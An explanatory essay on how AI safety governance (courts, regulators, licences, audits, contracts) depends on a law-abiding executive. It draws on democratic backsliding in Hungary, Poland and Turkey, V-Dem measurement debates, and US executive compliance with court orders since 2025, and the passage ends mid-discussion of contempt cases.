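# How AI safety governance depends on a law-abiding executive, and which designs hold up without one

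## Democratic backsliding and what AI safety plans ask of government

AI safety governance is the body of laws, agencies, contracts and promises through which governments and companies try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most proposals for strengthening it give the central role to some part of the state, so they assume the government will obey its own laws. Research on democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by the people elected to run them, gives reasons to doubt that this will always hold, as do events in the United States since 2025.

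In a hypothetical case, a national AI regulator tests a new model, finds that it gives real help to people who want to build biological weapons, and orders the developer to withhold it. The developer thinks the tests were poor and sues. Every step before and after the lawsuit depends on a law-abiding executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the departments that answer to them.

1. The regulator tests the model. The executive must act, by filling posts and spending the money that the legislature voted. It must also hold back from dismissing a director over an unwelcome finding.
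2. The regulator orders the developer to withhold the model. The executive must hold back from cancelling the order as a favour to a friendly company, and from turning the same power on a company with which it has some unrelated quarrel.
3. The developer sues. Here too the executive must hold back. A company that expects to lose its government contracts or its export permissions for suing will probably not sue.
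4. The court rules. The executive must act, by giving the judge an honest account of the facts, and must leave the judge alone afterwards.
5. Someone carries out the ruling. If the regulator won, the executive must act, because the developer might release the model anyway. If the regulator lost, the executive must stop. Courts have no police of their own: the marshals who enforce federal court orders in the United States belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

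None of this requires the executive to have good judgment about AI or to like the regulator. Governments often lose court cases they care about, and in a healthy democracy they comply even when they object.

### Rule of law and rule by law

The chain depends on the rule of law, meaning that public, general rules bind officials as well as everyone else, and independent courts apply those rules. A secret order is not public, a rule written to hit one company is not general, and a judge whom the losing minister can dismiss is not independent.

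Under rule by law, a government also works through statutes, decrees and hearings, but it uses them to manage other people and evades them when they are inconvenient. From outside, this can look like the rule of law. The difference shows mainly when laws or rulings go against the government, which is why executive compliance, the executive's obedience to such laws and rulings, matters so much in what follows.

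A statute might require a licence before anyone releases a powerful model. Under the rule of law, an AI company can read the standard, meet it, and appeal if the licensing office refuses. Under rule by law, the same statute lets the government pressure the company on any subject, because the company knows that its next licence depends on staying in the government's favour.

### Why backsliding usually stays legal

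*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016), the standard account of how democracies weaken, defines backsliding broadly. The term covers any case in which state actors weaken or abolish the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, including military coups. Later writers often limit it to the actions of elected leaders, which is the sense that matters for AI governance.

The form of backsliding most relevant to AI policy is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. An elected executive weakens the checks on its own power one at a time, through legal channels such as a referendum, a new constitution, or a friendly majority in the legislature or on the courts. By definition, each change is voted on or lawfully decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's will. In Turkey, Bermeo's main example, a 2010 referendum approved some two dozen constitutional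 amendments and gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

Coups have meanwhile become rarer. By Bermeo's count, five elected leaders suspended their own constitutions outright in the 1990s, but this happened in only one democracy, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Bermeo argues that foreign donors now cut aid after a coup and election observers have made crude fraud on polling day harder to get away with, so leaders who want more power have learned to get it in ways that are less likely to be punished.

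Legal steps are harder to oppose than illegal ones. Ordinary democracies also change their election rules and media laws, so proving a bad motive is difficult. Foreign critics of a law passed by an elected parliament appear to be attacking the country's sovereignty. At home, each change is too small or too technical to draw mass protests, and the judges and journalists who do object are easy to dismiss as special interests. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021), which draws on sixteen cases including the United States, similarly concludes that small, successive abuses divide and disorient the opposition, and that they work best in a polarised country where the ruler controls the legislature.

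Bermeo also takes the leaders' reasons seriously. The three elected presidents before Ecuador's Rafael Correa had each lost office early because of protests, hostile media and the manoeuvres of legislators and judges, so Correa's moves against those institutions were partly defensive. Several of the Turkish reforms reduced the power of military and civilian elites with poor democratic records. Some of the institutions that backsliding governments attack do shield corruption.

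An executive that reorganises an AI regulator or penalises a developer will usually have a legal theory, considerable public support and, sometimes, a decent argument. So a safeguard that applies only when the government openly breaks with the constitution will probably never be used.

### How far the United States has moved, and how anyone knows

The most widely used measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to score hundreds of features of political life. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines electoral democracy (free and fair elections, broad suffrage, and freedom of speech and association) with a liberal component (checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts, civil liberties, and equality before the law).

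Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, score the United States at 0.57 for 2025, down from 0.75 in 2024. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. They report that a drop of that size took over four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in Turkey. V-Dem now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy and no longer as a liberal one, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026).

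The index's components matter more for AI governance than its total. Legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, a loss of about 29 percent, though the report calls it one-third. On a separate scale from 0 to 4, the experts' score for congressional oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. Judicial constraints slipped much less, from 0.90 to 0.84, but three of the five components of that measure declined substantially. Two of them measure whether the government complies with court rulings, and the third measures the high court's independence. On V-Dem's evidence, American courts still constrain the president a good deal, but government compliance with their rulings, the last link in the chain above, has started to weaken.

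Even whether an executive has complied with a court ruling is a matter of judgement. When the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different legal provision. Nord and colleagues say this in effect circumvented the court. A government lawyer would answer that a law-abiding government can be expected to turn to another statute after losing under the first.

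The figures have other limits too. V-Dem's experts rescore elections only in election years, so the election part of the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote, and the November 2026 midterms will first count in the 2026 scores. The US rank is less certain than the score. The score has a standard deviation of 0.054, and countries within one standard deviation of it rank from roughly 42nd to 61st. Some of the report's language is also heated. It calls the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president alone controls the executive branch, a "fringe" doctrine, while noting that the Supreme Court has widened the president's control over federal spending.

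Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators make a similar complaint in a commentary at the back of the report by Nord and colleagues. They stand behind the data but think some of the conclusions are overstated, especially those about the world as a whole. They object to averages dominated by a few very large countries, and they call the cut-off points between regime types arbitrary. They do not dissent on the United States, and describe its fall as the big story of the year and the largest annual decline in the country's history.

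A deeper objection is that the experts' standards may have changed. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for global decline in what they call objective indicators, facts that any competent coder would record the same way, and found little evidence of it. Ruling parties kept losing elections at about the same rate as in the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk, constitutional limits on executives had held steady or grown slightly, and leaders were no more likely than before to evade term limits. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer died for their work.

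Little and Meng see two possible explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' scores. Leaders may have moved to subtler methods that simple counts miss, or a decade of alarming headlines may have made coders gloomier. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes that coders' standards stay constant. If all coders became harsher together, the scores would show a decline. Little and Meng think the second explanation accounts for at least some of the gap. They accept that particular countries have backslid, including Hungary and Venezuela.

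V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues answered with an experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025). They surveyed 334 of the project's own coders, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half of the coders, chosen at random, answered a question about global democracy before the questions about their own country; the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about global democracy affected how coders judged their own countries, the first group should have given lower ratings. Its ratings were only slightly lower, at 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap that chance could easily explain. Answering the global question first did make coders more pessimistic about trends in restaurant quality in their countries, which the researchers had asked about as a comparison.

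That result is only partly reassuring. Changing the order of two questions is a weak stand-in for ten years of news coverage, the small difference was in the direction Little and Meng would predict, and the researchers were testing their own project. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), by another group, uses observable facts to predict the expert indices. Its estimates fall in between, showing a decline that starts later and is milder than some of the indices suggest.

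Little of this applies to the American figure. The objective data stop around 2021 and cover world averages, and a slow drift in the mood of coders everywhere could not easily produce a fall of 0.18 in one country in one year, when 175 of the 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. A bias peculiar to American experts is harder to rule out, since American academics lean strongly towards the president's opponents. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that scholars who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than the other experts surveyed, but a comparison among experts would miss a bias that all of them share. The objective measures, however, count constitutional limits on executive power, which can stay on paper while compliance falls, so they can miss the kind of decline to which AI governance is most exposed.

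An index is little help in judging a particular safeguard. Democratic Erosion (2024), a research consortium, advises in a guide to these measures that expert scores and objective data suit comparisons between countries and over time, while records of specific events better show how erosion and resistance to it work in practice. For AI governance, events such as a contract ban, a dismissal or a disobeyed order are better evidence than index scores.

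### What the safety plans rely on

Proposals for AI safety draw on a fairly short list of mechanisms, and each asks something different of the executive.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it asks of the executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Judges decide whether a developer, a regulator or an official broke the law | Obedience to rulings it loses |
| Agencies | Specialist staff write rules, test models and investigate accidents | Money and appointments, and no dismissals over unwelcome findings |
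| Contracts | A developer sets terms on how customers, including the government, may use its model | Readiness to walk away from terms it dislikes without punishing the seller |
| Licences | A developer needs permission before it trains, releases or exports a model | Decisions on published grounds, whoever is applying |
| Audits | A third-party auditor, a private body independent of the developer, checks its models or safety practices | Freedom for auditors to report bad news, and usually some official response to it |
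| Voluntary commitments | Developers promise tests, disclosures or limits that no law requires | No pressure on developers to drop the promise |

In practice, voluntary cooperation and licensing can be hard to tell apart. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic, a frontier developer, could in theory have ignored. The government's leverage was the threat of further damage to an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Although cooperation is formally voluntary, a company that receives such a request bears most of the burdens of a licence without published criteria or rights of appeal.

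Informality also makes the government's own plans fragile. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* how the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch the president sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026. The order would have set up a voluntary process and disclaimed any mandatory authority, but it fell through after a few last-minute calls.

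Two tests help to sort the mechanisms. A mechanism passes the punishment test if it still works when the executive penalises firms for using it or for refusing the executive's demands. For example, if a developer's contract forbids the use of its model for mass surveillance, but the government can respond by shutting the developer out of all federal business, the clause protects only to the extent that the developer can afford to lose that business. A mechanism passes the defiance test if it still works when the executive ignores or evades a court ruling against it. A right to challenge an unlawful release order in court fails this test if the only remedy is another order to the same officials.

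A mechanism can pass one test and fail the other. A published audit needs no court ruling to take effect, so an executive's defiance of the courts hardly matters, but an auditor who depends on government contracts may never publish. Both tests measure only how much of a safeguard is left once the executive has acted, whether or not the executive is right. They apply even when a president acts on a sincere, and perhaps correct, belief that a supplier's terms endanger soldiers.

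Both tests concern an executive that does something hostile. Often, though, the executive just fails to act. It leaves posts empty, lets deadlines pass and opens no investigations. The effect of a rule then depends on its default outcome, which is what happens if the executive does nothing. If a law forbids release until the regulator approves, an inactive regulator blocks every model. The same regulator would let every model through under a law that had identical safety standards but allowed release unless the regulator objected within thirty days. Which default is better depends on whether one worries more about dangerous releases or about government inaction harming companies, and people who otherwise agree about AI safety can disagree about that.

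### The case for graceful degradation

Engineers say a system degrades gracefully if it keeps working, though less well, after a part fails, as an aircraft can still land after losing an engine. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, applies this idea to AI law, treating the executive branch as the part that may fail. The essay starts from a common assumption among people who write AI policy, that technical expertise, implementation and oversight will all sit in the executive branch. The Biden administration relied on voluntary commitments, agency reporting requirements, procurement guidance and expertise inside bodies such as NIST, the federal standards institute. The Trump administration wants less regulation but has also worked mostly through executive action.

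The essay argues that AI laws are brittle when they depend on executive cooperation. As evidence, it notes that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in its first week, that the Defense Department tried to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that the administration tried to override state AI laws. It adds that such risks are not unique to one president, and that policy should be "somewhat user-agnostic," built on the expectation that one's allies will lose office.

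The essay's remedy is to spread authority out and write it into statute. Besides a whistleblower law that lets whistleblowers bypass the Labor Department if it stalls, the essay proposes independent technical advice for Congress, which had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. A more ambitious version would add a federally funded network of experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help state attorneys general and courts judge AI products. The author acknowledges that spreading authority out will also slow down a future administration with good policies, and that some state experiments will be unwise.

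The essay's diagnosis is more convincing than parts of its remedy. To show that a crisis can push Congress into legislating, it cites the American Rescue Plan Act as a bipartisan measure, but that law passed in 2021 without a single Republican vote. V-Dem's evidence also casts doubt on the essay's confidence in statute. Statutes outlast executive orders, which the next president can revoke, but Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected money that Congress had appropriated, despite a 1974 law against doing so. The administration regards that law as an unconstitutional limit on the president. A network of experts at the Federal Trade Commission would depend on such money and on commissioners whom the president appoints. An advisory office inside Congress would be much better placed, since the president would neither staff nor run it, but Congress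 could close it, as it closed the last one.

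## Courts, regulators and companies in Hungary, Poland and Turkey

Elected governments in Hungary, Poland and Turkey weakened courts and regulators of the kind that AI safety plans rely on. Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, the Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003. These cases don't concern AI, but they are useful because enough time has passed to see which protections failed, how long others lasted, and what a later government could restore.

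### Autocratic legalism

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes elected leaders who treat their victory as a mandate to dismantle constitutional checks by legal means. The political scientist Javier Corrales had first used the phrase for Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, where the government passed new laws, reinterpreted old ones to suit itself, and left inconvenient ones unenforced. Scheppele's main example is Hungary, where Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 but 68 percent of the seats. Fidesz could then amend the constitution alone, because an amendment required only a single two-thirds vote in parliament's one chamber. Even so, it needed three years to capture the Constitutional Court.

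Scheppele adds to Bermeo an account of how the new autocrats punish their opponents, which is her most important addition for companies. The autocrats seldom jail opponents for long, preferring "economic measures that might easily be confused with bad luck in free markets", such as a lost job, a drop in advertising, or an offer for the business that the owner cannot refuse. Courts offer little help, because few constitutions recognise a right to keep a job or to run a firm free of inspections. A company that loses its government contracts may be in much the same position.

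The concept is easier to apply to a government's whole record than to a single act. Orbán and Erdoğan each added judges to his country's constitutional court while giving it many more cases to hear. Scheppele reports that critics could not tell whether the new judges were meant to pack the court or to help it with the larger caseload.

### Ending a regulator's term early

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. The law allowed his removal only on narrow grounds, such as long incapacity, a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest. Parliament abolished his office from 1 January 2012 without using any of these grounds, and created a new authority headed by Attila Péterfalvi, who received a nine-year term. The government argued, correctly, that each EU member state may choose how to organise data protection.

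The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014), held that Hungary should have let Jóri, its data protection supervisor, finish his term. The Court reasoned that if a state can cut a supervisor's term short, the supervisor may practise "prior compliance" and do what politicians want before they ask. The Court had already ruled against Germany and Austria over the independence of their data protection authorities (Peers 2014), so it was not holding Hungary to a special standard.

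The judgment came more than two years after Jóri left and less than six months before his term would have ended. The Court refused Hungary's request to limit the judgment's effects in time, and Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* took this to imply that Jóri should be reinstated. Instead, the government apologised and paid him compensation, and Péterfalvi stayed in office. For-cause removal protection got Jóri some money but did not keep the regulator independent for the rest of his term. The US Supreme Court case Trump v. Slaughter concerned the same kind of protection, and the EU AI Act also requires independent national authorities. Any legislature that can close one office and open another can get around such rules the way Hungary did.

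A government that can fill a regulator's seats when it is created does not need to dismiss anyone to control it. Hungary's media laws of 2010 created a Media Council of five members, whom parliament elects by a two-thirds vote for nine years. A two-thirds rule normally forces parties to agree on candidates, but Fidesz had two-thirds by itself and chose all five. Klubrádio, a radio station critical of the government, won a series of court cases between 2011 and 2013 before the council granted its frequency. It lost the frequency in 2021, when the council refused to renew its licence over late paperwork. Hungarian courts upheld the refusal, and the station continued online. The paperwork had been late, but the European Commission thought the breaches too minor to justify the decision and sued Hungary. An AI licensing office with strict filing rules would have the same discretion to refuse a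 renewal over late paperwork.

### Forcing judges to retire

Hungary also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, starting in January 2012. Halmai (2018), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, counts about 274 judges who had to leave, including six of the twenty county court presidents, four of the five appeals court presidents and twenty of the seventy-four Supreme Court judges. The judges who ran the courts tended to be the oldest, so the change opened up a large share of the management posts.

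Hungary's Constitutional Court struck the law down in July 2012, with retroactive effect. But it held that its judgment alone could not reinstate any judges, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *J.B. and Others v. Hungary*. At least one judge then won her post back through a labour court, according to D&T's *Judge reinstated after forced into retirement* (2012).

In November 2012, after a five-month fast-track procedure, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the law in its *Judgment in Case C-286/12 Commission v Hungary*. Hungary had said the law would make the retirement age uniform across the public sector and create more openings for young lawyers. The court accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the law did not fit them. The general pension age was about to rise from 62 to 65 over eight years, while the judges' retirement age had dropped by eight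 years at once. The rush of vacancies in 2012 would also leave very few openings in the years after.

The Hungarian Government's *Prime Minister’s comments regarding the Luxembourg Court of Justice’s decision* records Orbán's reply that the Court had ruled on a provision that no longer existed. He was right, since Hungary's Constitutional Court had annulled it. A rights group told EUbusiness that younger judges had by then replaced about 200 of those who had left. A 2013 law offered the retired judges their jobs back or compensation. Most took the money, and those who returned regained their leadership posts only if these were still vacant. The European Commission (2013) closed its case that November. Although Hungary had complied with both courts, the government kept its new court presidents.

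Poland tried something similar in 2018, lowering the retirement age on its Supreme Court from 70 to 65. This affected 27 of 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, who kept coming to work. In October the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law before hearing the full case. The judges were back within days, and parliament repealed the measure before the end of the year. The main difference from Hungary was that the order came sooner, three and a half months after the judges' retirement date and before anyone had replaced Gersdorf. A dismissed AI regulator, or a developer facing an unlawful ban, would need an order suspending the dismissal or ban within weeks.

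### Rulings that had no effect

Law and Justice had a reasonable grievance when its dispute with Poland's Constitutional Tribunal began. Shortly before the 2015 election, the outgoing parliament had chosen five new judges, two of them for seats that would fall vacant only after the new parliament had convened. The Tribunal later ruled those two choices invalid. But the new Law and Justice majority replaced all five and passed a law that slowed the Tribunal and required two-thirds majorities for its decisions.

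On 9 March 2016 the Tribunal struck that law down. Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the ruling in the official journal. The government argued that the judges had ignored the procedure in the new law, so their decision was not a ruling. Under the Polish constitution, Tribunal judgments take effect on publication, so the government could block the ruling simply by not publishing it. The Supreme Court's judges resolved that courts should respect unpublished rulings, and several city councils promised to do so. The Tribunal kept resisting until December 2016, when its president's term ended and the government's preferred candidate took over. The ruling was finally published in 2018, with a note calling it unlawful, long after other legislation had replaced the law it struck down.

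In Turkey, other judges defied the Constitutional Court. Can Atalay, a lawyer serving eighteen years for his alleged part in the 2013 Gezi Park protests, won a seat in parliament from prison in May 2023. That October the Constitutional Court ruled that keeping him there violated his rights. A chamber of the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest criminal court, refused to comply and filed criminal complaints against the Constitutional Court judges who had voted for him. It argued that the constitution denies parliamentary immunity to people accused of crimes against the state. The Constitutional Court ruled for Atalay again in December, but the Court of Cassation again refused to comply, and in January 2024 parliament stripped him of his seat. Two years after the first ruling he was still in prison. Erdoğan had criticised the Constitutional Court while presenting himself as a referee between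 the two courts. A president may never have to disobey a ruling himself if friendly judges on other courts do so.

Rulings from abroad can fail in the same way. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU, held that Hungary had unlawfully ended the term of its Supreme Court president, András Baka, after he criticised the government's judicial reforms. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) points out that, to comply, Hungary needed only to pass a law protecting judges from removal and safeguarding their freedom of expression. It had not done so despite seven decisions by the committee of European governments that supervises such judgments. In April 2026 Amnesty International Hungary (2026) found that judges at the country's highest court were still vulnerable to arbitrary removal and reprisals.

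### Taxes, rules and seizures aimed at companies

In 2014 Hungary introduced a tax on advertising revenue with a top rate of 40 percent, which it later raised to 50. In practice only one company, the television channel RTL Klub, paid the top rate. The government said that large firms should carry a larger share of public burdens. RTL had a rich foreign parent and could afford to fight the tax. Its news programmes became more critical of the government, and in March 2015 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether the tax gave smaller firms an illegal subsidy. Within months the publicity and outside pressure led Hungary to switch to a flat rate of 5.3 percent. Six years later the Court of Justice held that the original tax had not been an illegal subsidy.

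A 2017 Hungarian law required foreign universities to teach in their home country as well, and to operate under a treaty between the two governments. The law was general in form, but it threatened the Central European University in Budapest most. The university moved its American degree programmes to Vienna in 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union found the law unlawful in October 2020.

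The Turkish government took over companies outright after the failed coup of July 2016, which it blamed on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. Turkish judges could already appoint trustees to run a firm suspected of serious crimes. That September, a decree issued under the state of emergency transferred the trustees' powers to the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, a state body that normally protects depositors when banks fail, and allowed it to sell the firms. By mid-2017 the fund was running about 965 companies with some 46,000 employees and assets of around 41 billion lira, then roughly $11 billion.

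The seizures met very little resistance. Police had arrested two members of the Constitutional Court within days of the coup attempt, and in October 2016 the court ruled that it could not review emergency decrees. The government faced a real emergency and may have been right about some of the firms. But owners lost control of their companies on suspicion, often years before any verdict, and the seizures continued after the emergency ended in 2018. In September 2025 the fund took over 121 companies belonging to the owner of two large broadcasters, Habertürk and Show TV, as part of a money-laundering investigation.

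### The dual state

In *The Dual State* (1941), Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until 1938, described two systems of government operating side by side in Nazi Germany. The normative state consisted of the courts and offices that went on applying statutes to contracts, property and wages. The prerogative state did as it liked in any matter it considered political. Because the political authorities also decided which matters were political, the normative state governed only what they left to it. Fraenkel thought the regime kept ordinary law because a capitalist economy needs enforceable contracts, though Jews soon lost even that protection.

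Nazi Germany was far more violent than any of these three countries, so only the structure of Fraenkel's account applies to them. *Schrödinger's Judiciary* (Vincze 2024) describes a much milder version of that structure in Orbán's Hungary. The government said its courts were in excellent shape and critics called them captured. Vincze argues that both could be right, because a few loopholes and a few trusted people in court management are enough to rig the system when the outcome matters to someone powerful.

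A frontier developer would probably be on both sides of Fraenkel's line between ordinary law and executive discretion. Ordinary law would still govern its leases, salaries, copyright disputes and sales to private customers, and its lawyers could truthfully tell investors that the courts worked. But AI safety governance is mostly about other decisions: whether a powerful model may be released or exported, and on what terms an army may use it. These decisions touch on national security, where judges defer to the executive even in healthy democracies.

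A frontier AI developer's value seems more likely to attract political control than to deter it, even though a government that wants investment in AI needs developers to trust the law. Orbán's government courted German carmakers with subsidies while it put pressure on broadcasters, banks and foreign supermarket chains. The carmakers produced for export and could build their next factory elsewhere, while the others depended on Hungarian customers, and the broadcasters also influenced what voters heard. A frontier developer is as valuable as a carmaker, but its products affect what people read and believe, and it cannot easily move its data centres abroad.

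### What later governments could restore

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, and conceded that night. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) describes Magyar as a former Fidesz insider. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports preliminary results of 53 percent of the vote and 138 of 199 seats for Tisza, whose final share of seats was 71 percent. Tisza's two-thirds majority gave Magyar the power to amend the constitution at will, which Fidesz had gained in 2010, also with 53 percent of the vote.

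The new government had a use for it, because many of Orbán's appointees had terms running well past the election, including President Tamás Sulyok, whose term would have lasted until 2029. Magyar called on Sulyok, the Constitutional Court's Fidesz-linked judges, the head of the Supreme Court, the prosecutor general and others to resign. In the summer he turned to a constitutional amendment to remove Sulyok and Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the plan was rushed and lacked due process. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, called the removals "perilous but necessary". According to Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, many Hungarians broadly supported the government's course.

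This takes the same form as what Orbán did to Jóri and Baka. The defence is that a fixed term also protects officials whom a defeated government installed to preserve its influence. The government that makes an AI regulator's first appointments will probably benefit most from long, protected terms.

Donald Tusk's government took office in Poland in December 2023 without a supermajority and with a hostile president, Andrzej Duda. Duda and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, blocked important parts of its judicial programme, so the status of thousands of judges appointed under the old government's rules remained in dispute. In March 2024 Tusk's government stopped publishing the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings because some of the Tribunal's judges held their seats unlawfully. Szydło's government had also refused to publish Tribunal rulings, but Tusk's had a better argument, since the European Court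 of Human Rights had found in 2021 that a panel with one of those judges was not a lawful court.

Turkey has had no change of government to compare, and the record elsewhere is discouraging. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) cites a study of 102 attempts since 1900 to reverse a slide into autocracy, nearly 70 percent of which ended in democracy. Later research, however, found that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered in the past thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years. Such an episode need not end in autocracy, but the figure suggests that an AI law that survives one bad government may soon face another.

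### Outside courts and outside money

When officials in Hungary and Poland backed down, it was often because of pressure from the European Union, whose most direct tool was a daily fine. A 2017 Polish law had created a Disciplinary Chamber that could suspend judges, and one judge, Igor Tuleya, could not work for two years. Another law, in 2020, made it an offence for a judge to question a colleague's appointment. The government said that judges had become a caste that protected its own.

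In July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber, and when Poland did not fully comply, the Court fined it €1 million a day from that autumn. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU payments to the country. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 and replaced it. The Court halved the daily fine in April 2023, and it ended that June, having reached more than €550 million in total. The Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money, which probably put more pressure on Poland than the fine did.

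Deducting penalties from a country's EU funds works even when the government that lost the case refuses to cooperate. But the EU used its larger financial powers late and inconsistently. It froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds in December 2022, twelve years after Orbán took office. A year later, the Commission released about €10 billion in other funds after Hungary partly reformed its judiciary. The release came on the eve of a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block support for Ukraine, and the European Parliament sued over the decision.

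In June 2026 the EU was still withholding €16.4 billion from Hungary, according to Euronews' *Hungary submits revised EU recovery plan as MEPs demand transparency* (2026). Magyar's government then amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, and in October the EU released €4.2 billion of the money it had frozen in 2022, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Most of the rest had expired unspent. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for up to €10 billion more, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). The freeze never got Orbán to comply fully. It may have contributed to his defeat, since Tisza campaigned on recovering the money, but the party also campaigned on corruption, prices and failing public services.

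The United States has no equivalent, because no court stands above its Supreme Court and no outside body holds money that the federal government needs. The states, in turn, rely on funds from Washington. Turkey's experience suggests that an outside court can do little when nobody can withhold money to enforce its rulings. The European Court of Human Rights called in 2019 for the release of Osman Kavala, a businessman whom Turkey had jailed over the same protests as Atalay. The court ruled in 2022 that Turkey had not complied, and Kavala was still in prison three years later.

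In other ways the United States is better protected than Hungary was. No party can rewrite the US Constitution with one vote in one chamber, federal judges serve for life, and the states run their own courts and elections. But if the president unlawfully dismissed a regulator, that regulator could rely only on domestic courts. Hungary's judges were in the same position in July 2012, and most of them stayed retired although they won their case.

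## How the US executive has responded to court orders since 2025

No outside body can withhold money from the US federal government to enforce a judge's ruling, so rulings against the government take effect mainly because officials carry them out. Since January 2025, officials have obeyed most such rulings, though sometimes late and only after a judge threatened sanctions. Judges have found far more violations than legal scholars can remember under any other recent president.

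### What a judge can do to the government

The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) distinguishes rulings on a policy from orders to the officials responsible for it. A judge can declare a policy unlawful, suspend it while the case continues, or annul it, but officials who ignore such a ruling face no penalty. A judge can also issue an injunction, which orders an agency or official to do something or to stop doing it. Officials who disobey an injunction risk contempt, a court's formal finding that someone has defied it.

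A judge can use civil contempt to fine an agency, or to fine or jail the official in charge, until they obey. Sovereign immunity, which shields the government from claims it has not agreed to face, may limit these penalties, but it is unclear how far. Jailing someone requires US marshals, who work for the Justice Department. A statute obliges them to carry out lawful court orders, and presidents have not in the past told them to ignore a contempt order.

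Criminal contempt punishes disobedience after the fact, and it requires a prosecutor. Baude, Bray and Levy (2026) point out in *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* that a judge would normally refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the Justice Department. The rules let the judge appoint a private lawyer instead, but two Supreme Court justices have criticised the practice. The president can also pardon people convicted of criminal contempt, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1925, but cannot pardon civil contempt.

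Judges have long been reluctant to use these powers. In a 2018 survey of contempt cases against the federal government, the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo found that judges sometimes held agencies in contempt but rarely fined or jailed anyone. When they did, higher courts often stopped the penalty. In Parrillo's account, an order to an agency often begins a long negotiation in which the agency repeatedly asks for more time.

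The most prominent contempt case of the second Trump administration shows how slow the process can be. On 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, temporarily barred the government from sending groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador under an eighteenth-century wartime law. The migrants ended up in a Salvadoran prison anyway, and Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt. On appeal, one judge thought the order was too ambiguous to have been violated, while another thought it was perfectly clear. In April 2026 a divided panel told Boasberg to end the investigation, and that September the full appeals court heard the case. According to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026), the government argued that investigating crimes is a job for prosecutors,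 and many of the judges sounded sceptical. The argument has a constitutional basis, since prosecution normally belongs to the executive, but if it succeeds, the Justice Department will decide whether its own conduct is investigated.

Some judges have gone further and issued contempt findings. In early 2026 a judge in Minnesota fined a government lawyer $500 for every day that a released detainee went without his identity documents. The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* called this the only formal contempt finding against an official up to that point. In September a Trump-appointed judge held the administration in contempt over a deportation, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*. The government had sent an asylum-seeker to El Salvador in violation of three court orders, according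 to ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026).

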